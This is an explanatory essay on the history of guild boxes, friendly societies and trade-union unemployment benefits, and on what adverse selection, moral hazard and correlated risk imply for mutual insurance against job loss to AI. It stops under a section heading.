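# Mutual aid societies and AI job displacement: what the historical record suggests

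## What were mutual aid societies and what did they insure?

A mutual aid society is a group whose members pay into a common fund and draw on it in hardship. For several centuries before governments ran social insurance, working people in Europe and North America used these funds to cover illness, burials and, in a few trades, spells of unemployment. Craft guilds, clubs that met in pubs, American lodges, trade unions and national orders with hundreds of thousands of members all ran them.

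The history of mutual aid societies bears on a question that artificial intelligence has reopened, which is what workers' own funds can and cannot do when work disappears quickly. People who write, program, translate or analyse for a living now face displacement, meaning the loss of work to a machine or an AI system rather than to a temporary slump. Anyone proposing that they insure one another can consult a long record, but most of it concerns other risks. The typical society paid members when they were sick and paid for their funerals when they died. Trade unions paid people who had lost their jobs, and in Britain before 1911 almost no one else tried to.

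### Guild funds and their abolition

Some of the earliest documented funds belonged to guilds. In Kingston upon Hull, a port in northern England, rules survive for three religious guilds from before the Reformation, and all three promised members some protection. The guild of St John the Baptist would pay a weekly sum, for life if necessary, to any member who became "infirm, bowed, blind, dumb, deaf, maimed or sick". If he could not afford his membership fee, the guild took it out of the payment. The other two guilds fixed the amount, one at sevenpence a week and the other at fourteen pence. Wallis (2018) considers these sums generous for the time in *Guilds and Mutual Protection in England*.

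This went no further in England. The Reformation stripped the religious guilds of their property, and for the next three centuries the craft guilds gave their poor members charity at the officers' discretion. Wallis calls a scheme insurance only if members' contributions give them a right to a benefit on terms they know beforehand. He examined 38 sets of rules from 21 London guilds, and a smaller sample from provincial towns, and found no such right in any of them.

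Guilds in the Dutch Republic were associations of people in one trade, with compulsory membership and the backing of the town government. Some insured their members through a "box", a fund for those in need. Van Leeuwen's *Mutual insurance* (2020) counts at least 354 mutual schemes in the Netherlands in 1795, most of them guild funds. A sick member normally drew between a third and a half of his usual earnings. That was two to three times what charity paid, though for a shorter time, and it cost him no more than a few per cent of his income. His earlier draft, *Poor Relief and Guild Welfare in the early modern era* (2007), puts the benefit at two to three guilders a week and lists sickness, burial and sometimes widowhood and old age among the risks covered, but not loss of work. German guilds were less generous, since they often treated sick pay as a partial loan that the member repaid once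 he recovered, according to collective-action.info's *Guild boxes*.

It is harder to say how many people had this protection. In *Corporatism and Social Models in the Low Countries*, Prak (2014) thinks that no more than about 15% of Dutch guilds had a welfare fund or even an informal collection. But he also cites estimates that guild-related schemes covered 42% of the male labour force in Utrecht, 55% in Leiden and at least 22% in Amsterdam in 1811. These figures are compatible if the larger guilds were the ones with funds, which is how Wallis interprets the Dutch evidence.

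These funds were broadly solvent when the guilds were abolished. In Amsterdam, van Leeuwen notes, the guilds' income had exceeded their spending over the years, so they had accumulated capital. In 1796 and 1797 the National Assembly of the Batavian Republic, the revolutionary state that had replaced the Dutch Republic, debated what to do with the guilds. Advocates of free markets blamed them for high wages and prices and wanted them abolished. Their opponents wanted reform, and warned that abolition would destroy the mutual insurance too. The abolitionists eventually won. The French authorities, who by then governed the country, terminated guild activity in 1812. A decision of 1818 confirmed this, and the guilds' assets were liquidated in 1820. Prak finds that the motives for abolition were overwhelmingly political, and that town governments, including Amsterdam's, led the resistance.

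Some boxes carried on without their guilds. A government survey in 1820 found them still active in Guelders, Dutch Brabant and various towns in Holland, but all were struggling. The economy was poor, and nobody had to join any more.

### Box clubs, affiliated orders and lodges

British workers built up their insurance separately, through friendly societies, which were mutual societies that paid mainly sickness and funeral benefits. Whether these descended from guilds is disputed. Weinbren, in *'Imagined Families'*, traces their rituals, elected officers and burial benefits to guild tradition. Wallis looked for a line of descent and found none. Of the seventy or so societies from before 1780 that still existed in 1883, none had an identifiable tie to a craft guild, and the oldest in England, in Bethnal Green in east London, claimed to date from 1687. The societies' customs did resemble those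 of guilds, but Wallis has the better evidence on whether funds or members carried over.

The basic unit was the box club, a simple arrangement that Southall describes in *Neither State nor Market*. Each week members put their contributions into a box, which was usually kept by the landlord of the pub where the club met. A member who fell ill drew his benefit from the same box. Larger societies appointed fellow members as sick stewards, who visited the patient at home to help him and to check that he really could not work. If there was doubt, the society might ask for a medical examination. The weekly benefit continued until he recovered or reached the limit set by the rules, and then he resumed his contributions. Meetings were also social occasions, and some clubs set aside part of their income for drink. Because members paid and claimed in person at these meetings, everyone could see who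 was costing the club money.

These clubs were small and often short-lived. A contemporary estimate for 1801 was 7,200 clubs with about ninety members each, or 648,000 people in total. A count two years later found 9,672 societies with 704,350 members in England and Wales.

A fund with ninety contributors could not cover many long illnesses, and it was little use to a member who moved to another town. During the early nineteenth century, local clubs therefore began to join affiliated orders, which were national federations of branches. A branch now had to support travellers whom none of its members had ever met. *Trust Among Strangers* (Ismay, 2010) argues that the Oddfellows, the best known of the orders, solved this problem with initiation rituals that turned strangers into brothers. From the 1850s they also used actuarial science to calculate dues from recorded rates of sickness and death.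 The largest organisation in the movement, the Manchester Unity of Oddfellows, had nearly half a million members by 1875. *The world in 1913* (Weinbren, 2014) records that it had more than a million by 1910, which made it the largest friendly society in the world.

National totals are much less certain. Estimates run from four to six million members for the 1870s and from 6.3 to 9.5 million for 1910, partly because some societies never registered with the government. In Berkshire in 1872, unregistered societies made up 46.5% of the total. The societies that did report around 1870 had only about 1.4 million members, so the usual figure of four million depends heavily on guesses about the rest. *Social Policy by Other Means?* (Harris, 2018) gives a firmer minimum for 1910, when the 47 organisations in the societies' national conference had 5,801,135 members. Even on the lower figures, friendly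 societies were an ordinary part of working life. Weinbren estimates that about 80% of male workers belonged to one at some time.

In North America the equivalent was the fraternal order, which organised its members in lodges. In *From Mutual Aid to Welfare State*, Beito (2000) estimates that a third of adult American men belonged to lodges in 1910, and he calls that figure conservative. It counts all lodge members, not just those with sickness cover. Two of the orders, the Independent Order of Saint Luke and the United Order of True Reformers, were Black societies founded by former slaves, and both began with sickness and burial insurance. The Ladies of the Maccabees admitted only women and provided surgical care. Across the movement, Beito also finds hospitals, orphanages, homes for the elderly and scholarships. He wrote for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and regrets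 the passing of the lodges, but even he lists no weekly pay for the unemployed, and the closest benefit he describes is the job exchange.

### What the unions paid

Trade unions grew out of the same pub rooms as friendly societies. In the records before 1825, little distinguishes a union from a friendly society except its name and a rule restricting entry to one trade. Because union members shared a trade, their meetings also served as informal labour exchanges, where members passed on news of vacancies and employers came to find experienced workers.

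At first, unions helped unemployed members mainly by helping them look for work in other towns. In 1794 the shipwrights of Liverpool granted half a guinea for this purpose to a member who had lost his job "upon honourable terms" and could not find another in the town. Later, networks of local clubs gave members travelling in search of work a tramping benefit of food, lodging or money, often paid by the mile.

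Out-of-work benefit, a weekly payment to unemployed members who did not leave to look for work elsewhere, seems to have begun in London, where the large labour market gave them less reason to leave. The Friendly Society of Tin Plate Workers adopted a scheme in 1798 that Southall regards as essentially modern. A paid-up member who lost his job through no fault of his own received eight shillings a week. He had to call on a steward every day and answer questions about the state of the trade, and he lost a day's benefit for each day he missed. Other early schemes were more limited. Millwrights in Southwark paid benefit only from November to February, and the Manchester millwrights, who paid ten shillings a week in 1836, stopped after twelve weeks in any year. Benefits on this scale suited a man between jobs or a trade with a slack season. The slump of 1848, possibly the first to hit the whole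 country severely at the same time, showed how little they could do in a general depression.

A few unions of well-paid craftsmen responded with much larger schemes in the 1850s and 1860s. The model was the Amalgamated Society of Engineers, a national union of skilled metalworkers. Its members paid about a shilling a week (there were twelve pence in a shilling and twenty shillings in a pound), and its benefits in the 1860s were these:

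| Event | Benefit |
|---|---|
| Out of work | 10 shillings a week for 14 weeks, then a lower rate indefinitely |
| Sickness | 10 shillings a week for 26 weeks, then 5 shillings indefinitely |
| Old age or infirmity | 7 to 9 shillings a week, depending on years of membership |
| Disabling accident, blindness, paralysis and similar | Single grant of £100 |
| Death | £12 for a member's funeral, £5 for his wife's |
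| Dismissal for holding union office | Full previous wage |
| Vacancy in another town | Fare by railway, coach or steamboat |

The rules also mention a grant of £6 towards emigration, but with so many restrictions that the union may never have paid it. Widows and orphans seem to have received only discretionary gifts from a separate fund. The old-age benefit was closer to a disability pension than to retirement at a set age, because a member qualified if he was over fifty, had belonged for eighteen years and could no longer earn the ordinary rate in the trade.

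A skilled engineer earned thirty to forty shillings a week, so the weekly shilling cost him between 2.5% and 3.3% of his wage. It would have cost an unskilled labourer, who earned around ten shillings, a tenth of his. The out-of-work benefit replaced between a quarter and a third of the engineer's wage for the first fourteen weeks, much like sick pay from a Dutch guild. This would keep a family fed for a while, but it was never meant to maintain their usual standard of living.

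### Who had cover against losing a job

Friendly societies offered almost no unemployment insurance. Weinbren lists unemployment among the troubles they existed to relieve, but the payments he describes went to sick members and widows. Southall reports that in 1891 the Hearts of Oak, a large national society, only excused unemployed members from paying contributions. The Manchester Unity of Oddfellows and the Foresters, another large order, ran limited schemes for members travelling to find work and spent very little on them. Southall also reports that when a parliamentary committee looked into unemployment in the mid-1890s, Board of Trade officials could name only one society outside the unions that insured against it, the Loughton Mutual Labour Aid Society in Essex, which had fewer than forty members.

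Two government surveys recorded how many trade unionists were eligible for out-of-work benefit. In 1892, 43% were eligible, and in the metal trades 75%. By 1908 the figure for all unionists had risen to 63%, or 1,455,638 people, almost four times as many as in 1892, though Southall cautions that part of the change reflects different methods of calculation. Most of the growth came as wages rose and unions outside the old crafts could afford such schemes. In January 1909, during a deep recession, the unions were supporting far more people than the roughly 20,600 healthy men who wanted work and were supported by the Poor Law, the system of relief paid from local taxes and backed by the workhouse.

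Still, 1.46 million people were a small part of the British workforce. The largest groups without cover in 1908 were the unskilled, who could not afford the dues. Workers with irregular earnings would also struggle to stay covered, because only members who were up to date with their dues could claim. In 1892 miners and textile workers were generally covered only when a disaster such as a fire closed the pit or mill. Textile unions had extended their cover by 1908. Miners had less need for it, since pits tended to cut everyone's hours when work was short.

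Most women had no cover. A royal commission reported in 1874 that England and Wales had 460 registered women's friendly societies with 27,107 members, when the movement as a whole had millions. The true number was certainly higher, because 177 other women's societies sent in no return and many more had never registered. In Nottinghamshire in 1886, only 31 of at least 120 women's societies had registered. Women found it harder to get cover because they earned less and insurers thought them a worse risk. Until 1882, a husband also had a legal right to the benefits his wife had paid for.

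Office clerks, the nearest Victorian equivalent of knowledge workers, also tended to stay out of these societies, preferring to save on their own. They often earned no more than skilled manual workers and could have afforded the same dues. Weinbren cites research by the historian Paul Johnson, who found that clerks avoided benefit clubs because membership meant mixing with manual workers, which did not fit the middle-class respectability they wanted.

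### How a pool works, and what strains it

A worker who saves on his own might lose his job before he has saved enough. The Engineers' benefit of ten shillings a week for fourteen weeks came to 140 shillings, which a man putting aside a shilling a week would have needed two years and eight months to save. Pooling removes this timing problem. Each member pays a small, certain contribution in exchange for a larger benefit he will probably not need, and the fund can pay because only a few members need it in any given week.

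Suppose a union of 1,000 members on the same terms insures only against unemployment and charges no dues to members out of work. With thirty out of work, the other 970 pay in 970 shillings a week and the fund pays out 300. The remaining 670 shillings go into a reserve for bad years. With ninety out of work, the fund takes in 910 shillings and pays out 900, so almost nothing is left to save. With 200 out of work, it takes in 800 shillings and pays out 2,000. A reserve built up by saving 670 shillings a week for a year would cover that shortfall for 29 weeks. The real union also had to pay its sick and old members from the same weekly shilling, so its margin was thinner. The Royal Commission on Trade Unions of 1867 to 1869 argued that the craft unions' funds were too small for the benefits they promised. Southall answers that the unions kept growing, which brought in young members who paid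 for years before they claimed much.

The jump from thirty unemployed members to 200 is an example of correlated risk, which strikes many members of a pool at once. Pooling works well for misfortunes that strike people separately, like a broken leg, but an epidemic could exhaust a guild's reserves in a season. Dutch guilds coped by departing from their own rules: they raised contributions, cut benefits if a majority of members consented, or turned away new claimants. Van Leeuwen thinks the funds could not have lasted without this flexibility, even though it left members unsure of what they would get. Unemployment was almost inevitably a correlated risk for unions, because a slump in a trade affects everyone in it and a union's members all worked in the same trade or closely related ones.

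Adverse selection occurs because people who know they are at high risk have more reason to buy insurance, while people at low risk have more reason to leave once they see what the others cost. As healthy members leave, dues rise for those who remain, which drives out more of the healthy. Guilds avoided this by requiring everyone in the trade to belong, and the boxes of 1820 struggled because membership was no longer compulsory. Voluntary societies had weaker safeguards. They screened applicants, charged older entrants more, and made new members wait, typically six months to a year, before they could claim. Even so, friendly societies in the early nineteenth century frequently collapsed as their founding members aged, because young men did not want to join and pay for older members' illnesses.

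Funds also faced moral hazard, the change in people's behaviour that comes from being insured, which is different from fraud. A man with sick pay may stay in bed two days longer and recover properly, and a man with out-of-work benefit may refuse the first bad job and wait for a decent one. Southall points out that this freedom is a legitimate reason to insure, but somebody has to pay for it, and people use more of it when benefits are higher. Ten shillings a week left an engineer with a strong reason to go back to work, but it would have matched a labourer's entire wage. For sickness, funds kept the cost down with a week's wait before the first payment, a doctor's certificate and visits from fellow members. Unemployment was harder to check. To judge whether a man had looked for work and found none, a fund needed to know which employers were hiring and what they were paying.

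## Why could trade unions insure job loss when insurance companies could not?

A trade union knew which employers were hiring because its members worked for them. Southall uses this to explain why almost nobody else in Britain insured people against losing their jobs before 1911. An insurer has to know the local job market, watch how an unemployed man searches for work, and ensure that he stands to lose more from a false claim than he can gain. An insurance company could in principle pay for all of this, but Southall suspects that it might spend as much on private investigators as on benefits, which would give honest people at ordinary risk good reason not to join.

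Whoever insures unemployment must therefore already have knowledge of workers and a hold over them for some other purpose. Southall finds only three candidates. A government can use taxes to pay for the necessary administration. An employer knows his own workers, but he will insure them only if he means to keep them for years, and British employers before 1914 preferred to hire and fire as trade required. That left the unions, which collected news of jobs and wages anyway.

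People who knew the schemes first-hand gave much the same explanation. Frederic Harrison, a lawyer who sat on the Royal Commission on Trade Unions, argued in its minority report of 1869 that no friendly society could guarantee support to unemployed men unless it had "some means of operating on the labour market". Hubert Llewellyn Smith, the Board of Trade's first Commissioner for Labour, emphasised discipline more, writing in 1893 that an organisation's power to help depended largely on "the completeness of the hold which it has over the individuals relieved".

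The argument explains who could insure unemployment, but not who chose to. American unions had similar advantages but mostly didn't use them. Of 67 national unions in the United States that paid benefits of some kind in 1907, 63 paid a death benefit and only six paid an out-of-work benefit. Many of their leaders had long believed that high dues kept recruits away, and a small funeral benefit was far easier to run.

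### Rules against false claims

In some early British unions, a member who heard of a vacancy at his workplace had to report it or face a fine, loss of benefit or even expulsion. An officer wrote the vacancy in a book at the house of call, the pub where the trade met, and in some unions the man who had been looking longest was offered the job first. The foremen who did the hiring were often union members. The book shortened claims by getting men back to work. It also let the union test a claimant's honesty without an investigator, since a man who turned down a suitable job from the book was not looking very hard.

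The London Tin Plate Workers' scheme of 1798 tied the benefit to the search for work. A member under notice told the stewards when he was leaving and why, and they tried to find him a place. If they heard of none, one of them went with him to the treasurer on the first Saturday night to collect his money. He then had to visit a steward every day between ten in the morning and six in the evening. Those were working hours, so it was hard to draw benefit while secretly holding another job.

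The Cigar Makers' International Union, the only large American union with a weekly out-of-work benefit, had the most elaborate controls. Samuel Gompers, better known as the head of the American Federation of Labor, drafted the scheme, and payments began in January 1890. The benefit was three dollars a week. By the early 1900s a claimant faced these rules:

| Situation | Rule |
|---|---|
| New member | No benefit until he has been in good standing for two years |
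| Loses his job | Must bring a certificate of the cause from the union's collector in the shop, then spend a week on the register before payment starts |
| Loses it through drink or deliberately bad work | No benefit for eight weeks |
| Leaves of his own accord | No benefit until he has worked again for at least a week |
| Refuses a job, or fails to apply when told to | Benefit stops until he has worked again for at least a week |
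| Has drawn benefit for six weeks | Nothing for the next seven weeks |
| 1 June to 23 September and 16 December to 15 January | No benefit for anyone, though members out of work can postpone their dues |
| Has drawn $54 in a year | Nothing more that year, and four weeks' work before any further claim, unless he is over fifty |

The union used the certificate and the register to catch false claims. The seven-week gap, the closed seasons and the yearly maximum limited what any member could cost the fund, whether or not he was honest. A cigar maker who was genuinely out of work in July, during a closed season, got nothing. The yearly maximum was eighteen weeks of benefit, and until 1896 it had been $72. British unions more often reduced the benefit over time, as the Engineers did after fourteen weeks, so that a man had more reason to take a job the longer he was out.

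Fellow members could be too sympathetic to supervise each other strictly. The Cigar Makers also lent travelling money to members looking for work in other towns. Before 1890, local secretaries often made these loans out of pity to unemployed members who had no intention of travelling. The loans per member fell once the union had a proper out-of-work benefit. Sick funds had a similar problem, since an unemployed man whose union paid only sick benefit had an obvious incentive to claim it.

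Still, Southall thinks workmates could judge claims better than officials could. They knew the trade well enough to tell whether a man had given up too soon, and they knew they might soon have to make a claim themselves.

The heaviest penalty was expulsion. A British union member could claim benefits only while he remained a member, however much he had paid in. If the Engineers expelled a man and later readmitted him, their rules treated him "as if he had never been a member". A man expelled after paying a shilling a week for thirty years lost the £78 he had paid in and his claim to sick pay, a pension and a funeral grant. By then he was probably too old for the union to readmit him. An insurance company could cancel a cheat's policy, but it could not impose a comparable loss.

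### Refusing work below the standard rate

An ordinary insurer wants a claimant back in work as soon as possible, at almost any wage. Unions sometimes wanted a member to stay out of work rather than accept low pay. Each craft union set a standard rate, a local minimum wage, and a member could refuse work that paid less and still draw benefit. If an employer cut his pay below that rate, he could leave and claim as if he had been dismissed.

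The rule mattered most in a slump, when employers cut wages, partly because they had fewer orders and partly because unemployed men were desperate enough to accept less. Once a few accepted, the rest had to follow. With ten shillings a week from the union, an engineer could refuse the lower wage for a while. An insurer would regard his refusal as moral hazard, but supporting such refusals was a main purpose of the union's fund.

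Employers usually began with the older men, who were slower, often had failing eyesight and knew they would struggle to find another job. An older man with union support was less likely to undercut younger members, so they had a selfish reason to pay for benefits that went largely to older men. Southall uses this to explain why young men kept joining craft unions when they avoided friendly societies with many ageing members. A union card also marked its holder as well trained and helped him find work. Low-risk people therefore had reasons to join apart from the insurance.

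The Engineers' leaders managed the benefit as part of their wage policy. In good years the executive encouraged local branches to ask for higher wages by promising benefit in advance to anyone who lost his job as a result. In recessions it discouraged such claims by pointing to the state of trade and of the funds. Their secretary, William Allan, told the Royal Commission in 1867 that most of the union's strikes in the previous ten years had been against wage cuts, and at most six had been for increases. Unions could defend the standard rate only while their funds lasted, so in deep depressions they accepted large wage cuts and tried to reverse them later.

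It is less clear how much power the insurance gave unions. Boyer (1988), in *What Did Unions Do in Nineteenth-Century Britain?*, asks how union insurance policies worked and why they differed between occupations. He concludes that insurance helped unions attract and keep members, but did not significantly increase their leaders' power over employers or members.

Unions held on to members mainly through the out-of-work benefit. A man who left his union could get sickness and funeral cover from a friendly society, but nobody else would insure his job. He also had little to fall back on. Boyer infers from savings bank records that a typical young worker had no more than two or three pounds, one or two weeks' wages for an engineer. But this hold gave leaders little control over strikes. Unions generally kept paying the unemployed in full even while a strike was draining the fund, so young members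 risked little of their own cover by striking. In the Engineers, the branches kept their own money, which limited what head office could do with it.

American membership figures partly support the claim that benefits kept members from leaving. In the depression of the 1870s, when the Cigar Makers paid only strike benefit, their membership fell from 3,771 in 1873 to 1,016 in 1877. In the depression of 1893 to 1897, when they paid a full set of benefits, they lost less than 2% of their members. But the American carpenters' union lost more than half its members between 1893 and 1895, while the main printers' union, which spent about as much per member on benefits, lost only around a tenth. The printers' union bargained more effectively for its members, which probably mattered at least as much as the benefits.

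Southall and Boyer disagree less than they first appear to. Southall's detailed evidence on wage policy comes from the Engineers, who had the country's most comprehensive scheme and ran it better than most. Boyer's conclusion is about unions in general. The benefit could have been essential to the Engineers' strategy while making little difference to the balance of power in most other trades.

### The cost to members and outsiders

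The controls that unions used to prevent false claims also kept members obedient. A man could lose his pension if he worked through a strike, or accepted lower wages without showing good cause. The larger unions had elaborate appeals procedures, and Southall does not think they expelled people arbitrarily. But a member who lost his appeal had no contract to enforce, because the unions had never promised him any particular future benefit.

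Weaker workers could also lose their protection. In the Typographia, a small union of German-language printers in the United States, a member lost his out-of-work benefit if he proved unable to do the jobs he found. His local officers then had to recommend a sum in exchange for his rights as a member, so the union was in effect buying out the people most likely to need its help.

Union insurance did not cover workers outside the union, and it sometimes gave members a reason to keep them uncovered. *When do trade unions support universal demands?* (Adereth, 2024) compares railway unions in Britain and the United States, where mutual benefits had been essential to a strategy of organising only some of the workers. The American railway brotherhoods restricted their schemes to white men and resisted universal social insurance. The main British railway union also began by favouring voluntary provision,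 but by the early twentieth century it supported state health care and pensions. Running its own insurance did not inevitably lead a union to resist public insurance, though a union with a good scheme had less to gain from a public one.

### Why private insurers still do not sell it

Southall's explanation rests mainly on moral hazard. Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, asks why Americans can insure their lives, health and cars but can't buy insurance against job loss beyond what the government provides. He attributes this to adverse selection.

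His main source is the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of Americans over fifty and their spouses. Interviewers asked workers to estimate the percentage chance that they would lose their jobs in the next twelve months, and the next round of the survey showed who had lost them. Hendren used 26,640 of these forecasts, from 3,467 households, in surveys between 1992 and 2013.

On average, people put their chance of losing their job at 15.7%, but only 3.1% lost their jobs. Their forecasts still helped predict job loss. Among workers with similar jobs, wages, ages and lengths of service, each extra ten percentage points on the forecast was associated with about 0.8 points more job loss. Households also acted on what they knew. The spouses of people who feared for their jobs were more likely to start working. In a separate survey, households cut their food spending by 2.7% in the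 one to two years before the main earner became unemployed.

This knowledge can destroy a market. Take a worker with a 2% chance of losing her job, and suppose that everyone whose risk is at least as high as hers averages 8%. Any policy cheap enough to attract her will attract all of them too. To break even, the insurer has to charge for odds of 8 to 92, when her own odds are 2 to 98. She would pay about 4.3 times the fair price for her own risk, a markup of roughly 330%. Hendren writes the general ratio as

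T(p) = [E / (1 − E)] × [(1 − p) / p]

where p is a person's own risk and E is the average risk of everyone at p or above. An insurer can make money only if somebody is willing to pay the markup that this ratio implies.

Hendren estimates that even at the most favourable price, workers would have to pay a markup of 336%. He then estimates the markup they would be willing to pay, based on how much households cut spending and how often spouses take jobs when unemployment threatens. Most of these estimates are below 75%, so he concludes that no price would be profitable.

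The large gap depends on the 336% estimate, which relies on a model of how people misreport their own expectations. A second method with weaker assumptions shows only that the average markup must be at least 77%, barely above what people might pay. The case for "at any price" therefore relies on the first method. The survey also leaves out most younger workers, although the results hardly differ between people above and below 55.

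The usual remedies do not help much. If the policy covered only jobs lost six to twelve months after purchase, the minimum average markup would fall from 77% to 58%. If insurers accepted only people with at least five years in the same job, the markup would rise to 110%. Few people in that group lose their jobs, so the few who can predict that they will have a larger effect on the price.

Two American companies had tried to sell insurance against job loss by the time Hendren wrote. PayCheck Guardian started selling policies in 2008 and stopped in 2009, and industry consultants blamed customers who knew their own situation better than the insurer did. IncomeAssure sold cover on top of state benefits, at a markup that Hendren roughly estimates at more than 500%. In Britain, Southall knew of only one commercial exception, insurance for mortgage payments. Borrowers often had to buy it to get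 the loan, which limits adverse selection, and payouts went straight to the lender.

Hendren also argues that moral hazard is not the whole explanation. A policy that paid very little would hardly change anyone's behaviour, yet a person with no income would value even a little money highly. If moral hazard were the only obstacle, companies should at least be selling small policies. But he accepts that moral hazard and fixed costs together could rule out a market, and Southall's private investigators are one such cost. Both obstacles are probably real, and the craft unions had a way to deal with each.

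Unions responded to adverse selection by making new members wait before they could claim. In Hendren's data, people who lost their jobs within a year had rated their risk of job loss 19.7 points higher than those who kept theirs. For jobs lost between one and two years later, the difference was 9.4 points. A two-year wait like the Cigar Makers' would thus have excluded many, but not all, of the people who joined because they expected to lose their jobs.

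### What Swedish workers choose

Sweden gives more direct evidence, because workers there choose how much unemployment insurance to have. Everyone who meets a work requirement gets a low basic benefit. Workers can buy extra cover through funds that the unions originally set up. *Risk-based Selection in Unemployment Insurance* (Landais, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) matched official records of who bought the extra cover with records of every spell of unemployment. Between 2002 and 2006 the basic benefit was 320 kronor a day, just under a fifth of the median wage. The extra cover replaced 80% of previous earnings up to a cap and cost about 100 kronor a month, whatever the worker's risk of unemployment. About 86% of workers bought it.

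Workers who bought extra cover spent 135% more days unemployed in the following year than those who kept only the basic cover. Some bought it because they were at higher risk, and some stayed unemployed longer because they had better benefits. To separate the two effects, the researchers predicted each worker's unemployment from many facts, several of them largely outside the worker's control, such as how often the firm laid people off and the worker's place in the layoff order under Sweden's last-in, first-out rule. If both groups had been on basic cover, the buyers would still have had about 30% more days out of work.

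Landais and colleagues summarise the gap as 25 to 30% selection on risk and the rest moral hazard. Their two detailed calculations put selection at 25% and 38%, depending on which group's response to better benefits they use. They also compared people who had the same basic benefit, so that moral hazard could not distort the result. Those who dropped the extra cover when the government raised the premium in 2007 went on to have 22% more unemployment than those who had never bought it.

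Adverse selection therefore exists in Sweden, but it did not destroy the scheme. A subsidy helped, since before 2007 the premium covered only 31% of the difference in cost between the two levels of cover. But the researchers estimate that 83% of workers would still buy the higher level at a price equal to the extra cost of insuring the last person to join. This is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of Hendren, in which voluntary cover must always unravel. The explanation may be that Swedish workers were used to belonging to a fund, and that the funds did not have to build a customer base from nothing or make a profit.

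Moral hazard was the larger problem, and making insurance compulsory does not solve it. Extra cover for the workers who had declined it would have cost about 1,712 kronor a year each, and they had been unwilling to pay 720. Landais and colleagues conclude that forcing them to buy it would be inefficient, leaving aside any wish to redistribute money between the groups. Their result also helps justify the craft unions' low benefits, because moral hazard is much greater when a fund replaces 80% of wages than when it replaces a third.

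### Does a professional association have the same advantages?

Southall ended his paper by asking whether insecure employment might revive union insurance or lead to "some new system of mutuality". For accountants, translators or software engineers, a professional association is the obvious body to run such a scheme, but it has only some of the features of a craft union and lacks other important ones.

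An association knows the trade, and can survey pay, run a job board and ask experienced members whether a claim sounds plausible. But employers now advertise openly and do their own hiring, so the association can rarely offer a claimant a job to see whether he takes it. It is also harder to monitor a claimant's job search. In 1798 a steward could expect a man with a job to be in a workshop at noon, but a programmer can check in online at noon from anywhere, including another job. A freelance translator who has lost half her clients is neither clearly employed nor clearly unemployed.

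Professional associations vary widely in how severely they can punish a member who cheats. A body that controls the licence to practise, as in much of law and medicine, could threaten a heavier penalty than the Engineers could, though ending someone's career over a few weeks' benefit would be grossly disproportionate. In most other fields, an expelled member loses little of value. An association could give members more to lose by adding a pension or other long-term benefits, as the craft unions did, but it would then also gain the power those unions had over people who disagreed with them.

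Most associations also have no standard rate of pay, so a fund has no agreed rule for a member who turns down a job at two-thirds of her old salary. It must either keep paying her benefits or push her to take the job. If it pushes her, it helps lower pay for everyone else, and younger members lose one of the reasons craftsmen had for supporting their elders.

The association's best advantage is that people join early and for other reasons. If ordinary dues included the cover for every member, nobody could wait for bad news before buying it. If the association sold it as an optional extra, it would face the same problem as PayCheck Guardian. A programmer whose employer is testing an AI system on her work will usually know about it well before the people running a fund do. Hendren found minimum average markups above 50% in every occupational group he examined, including managers and technical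 specialists. But including the cover in everyone's dues makes membership more expensive for people in safe jobs, who can leave an association far more easily than an engineer could leave his union.

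## What happened when many members lost work at once?

Including unemployment cover in everyone's dues limits adverse selection, but it does not protect a fund when a fifth of its members lose their jobs in the same year. Many small union funds collapsed in slumps. The larger ones that survived usually did so by charging working members more or paying unemployed members less.

### Why more members do not solve the problem

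Suppose a share p of a union's members are out of work, each drawing a weekly benefit b, and only members with jobs pay dues. To cover the benefits, each working member has to pay

c = pb / (1 − p)

The contribution rises faster than the number of claimants, because a member who loses his job stops paying in when he starts drawing out. With the Engineers' benefit of ten shillings, the contribution is just over sixpence a week when 5% of members are out of work, about a shilling at 9%, and two shillings and sixpence at 20%. When unemployment rises fourfold, from 5% to 20%, the contribution therefore rises nearly fivefold.

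A union with a reserve does not have to change its dues every month. How large a reserve it needs depends on how far p strays from its average, and that depends on why members lose their jobs. If the reasons are unrelated, p hardly moves in a large union. If a slump is behind most of the losses, p moves a great deal. The correlation ρ between any two members' job losses measures the difference. It is zero when the losses are unrelated and one when the two always lose work together. In a union of n members, the variance of the share claiming is

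σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

where σ² is the variance for a single member, which equals p(1 − p) if p now stands for the average share out of work. The square root of the whole expression is the standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical year differs from the average.

Take an average of 5% out of work, and set ρ at 0.05 purely as an illustration. A correlation of 0.05 sounds negligible. It means that when one member is out of work, the chance that another is out too rises from 5% to a little under 10%. But it changes the fund's position completely:

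| Members | Standard deviation if job losses are unrelated | Standard deviation if ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2.3 percentage points | 5.4 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 4.9 |

Recruiting more members shrinks the term (1 − ρ)/n but doesn't change ρ. With this much correlation, the share of members out of work swings as widely in a union of 10,000 as in a club of twenty people whose job losses are unrelated. Ordinary sickness mostly strikes people separately, so box clubs had gained a lot by joining orders with hundreds of thousands of members. A union could not make unemployment predictable by adding members.

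Real slumps are harder on a fund than you would expect from the standard deviation. The claim rate cannot fall below zero, so swings of this size around an average of 5% mean many years with fairly low claims and a few with very high claims. The high-claim years also tend to come in a row, before the fund has rebuilt its reserve.

The federal Committee on Economic Security planned the American social security system in the 1930s. Its study *Social Security In America* acknowledges that no country had the data to calculate the risk of unemployment accurately. It also warns that a fund will inevitably become insolvent in a major depression if it provides for seasonal and technological job losses but saves little for long slumps.

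A fund could reduce ρ by taking in several trades, since they seldom all suffer equally, but the steadier trades are hard to persuade to join. Cohen (1921), in *Insurance Against Unemployment with Special Reference to British and American Conditions*, thought it highly unlikely that regularly employed workers would volunteer for a mixed fund, because they would in effect be subsidising everyone else. Official figures in the book, on the average cost of out-of-work benefit between 1900 and 1909, suggest how large the subsidy could have been. They cover unions with 404,090 members in building, engineering, shipbuilding and similar trades. About 36,500 members belonged to unions where the benefit cost thirty shillings or more per head, and 57,500 to unions where it cost under two shillings and sixpence. Some of this gap reflects more generous benefits, but a twelvefold difference would have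 given the cheaper unions a strong reason to stay out.

In the 1890s, some Swiss, German and Italian towns tried funds that covered workers from different trades. Berne opened one for non-union workers in 1893, and Cologne and Bologna followed in 1896. According to the Committee on Economic Security, these funds attracted mainly people in irregular occupations, and most soon closed. The Swiss town of St Gall made insurance compulsory for workers below a certain wage, but its fund lasted only two years, largely because those with steadier jobs did not want to pay. Funds limited to one trade had less conflict of this kind, but the same slump could hit all their members.

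### From tramping to a weekly benefit

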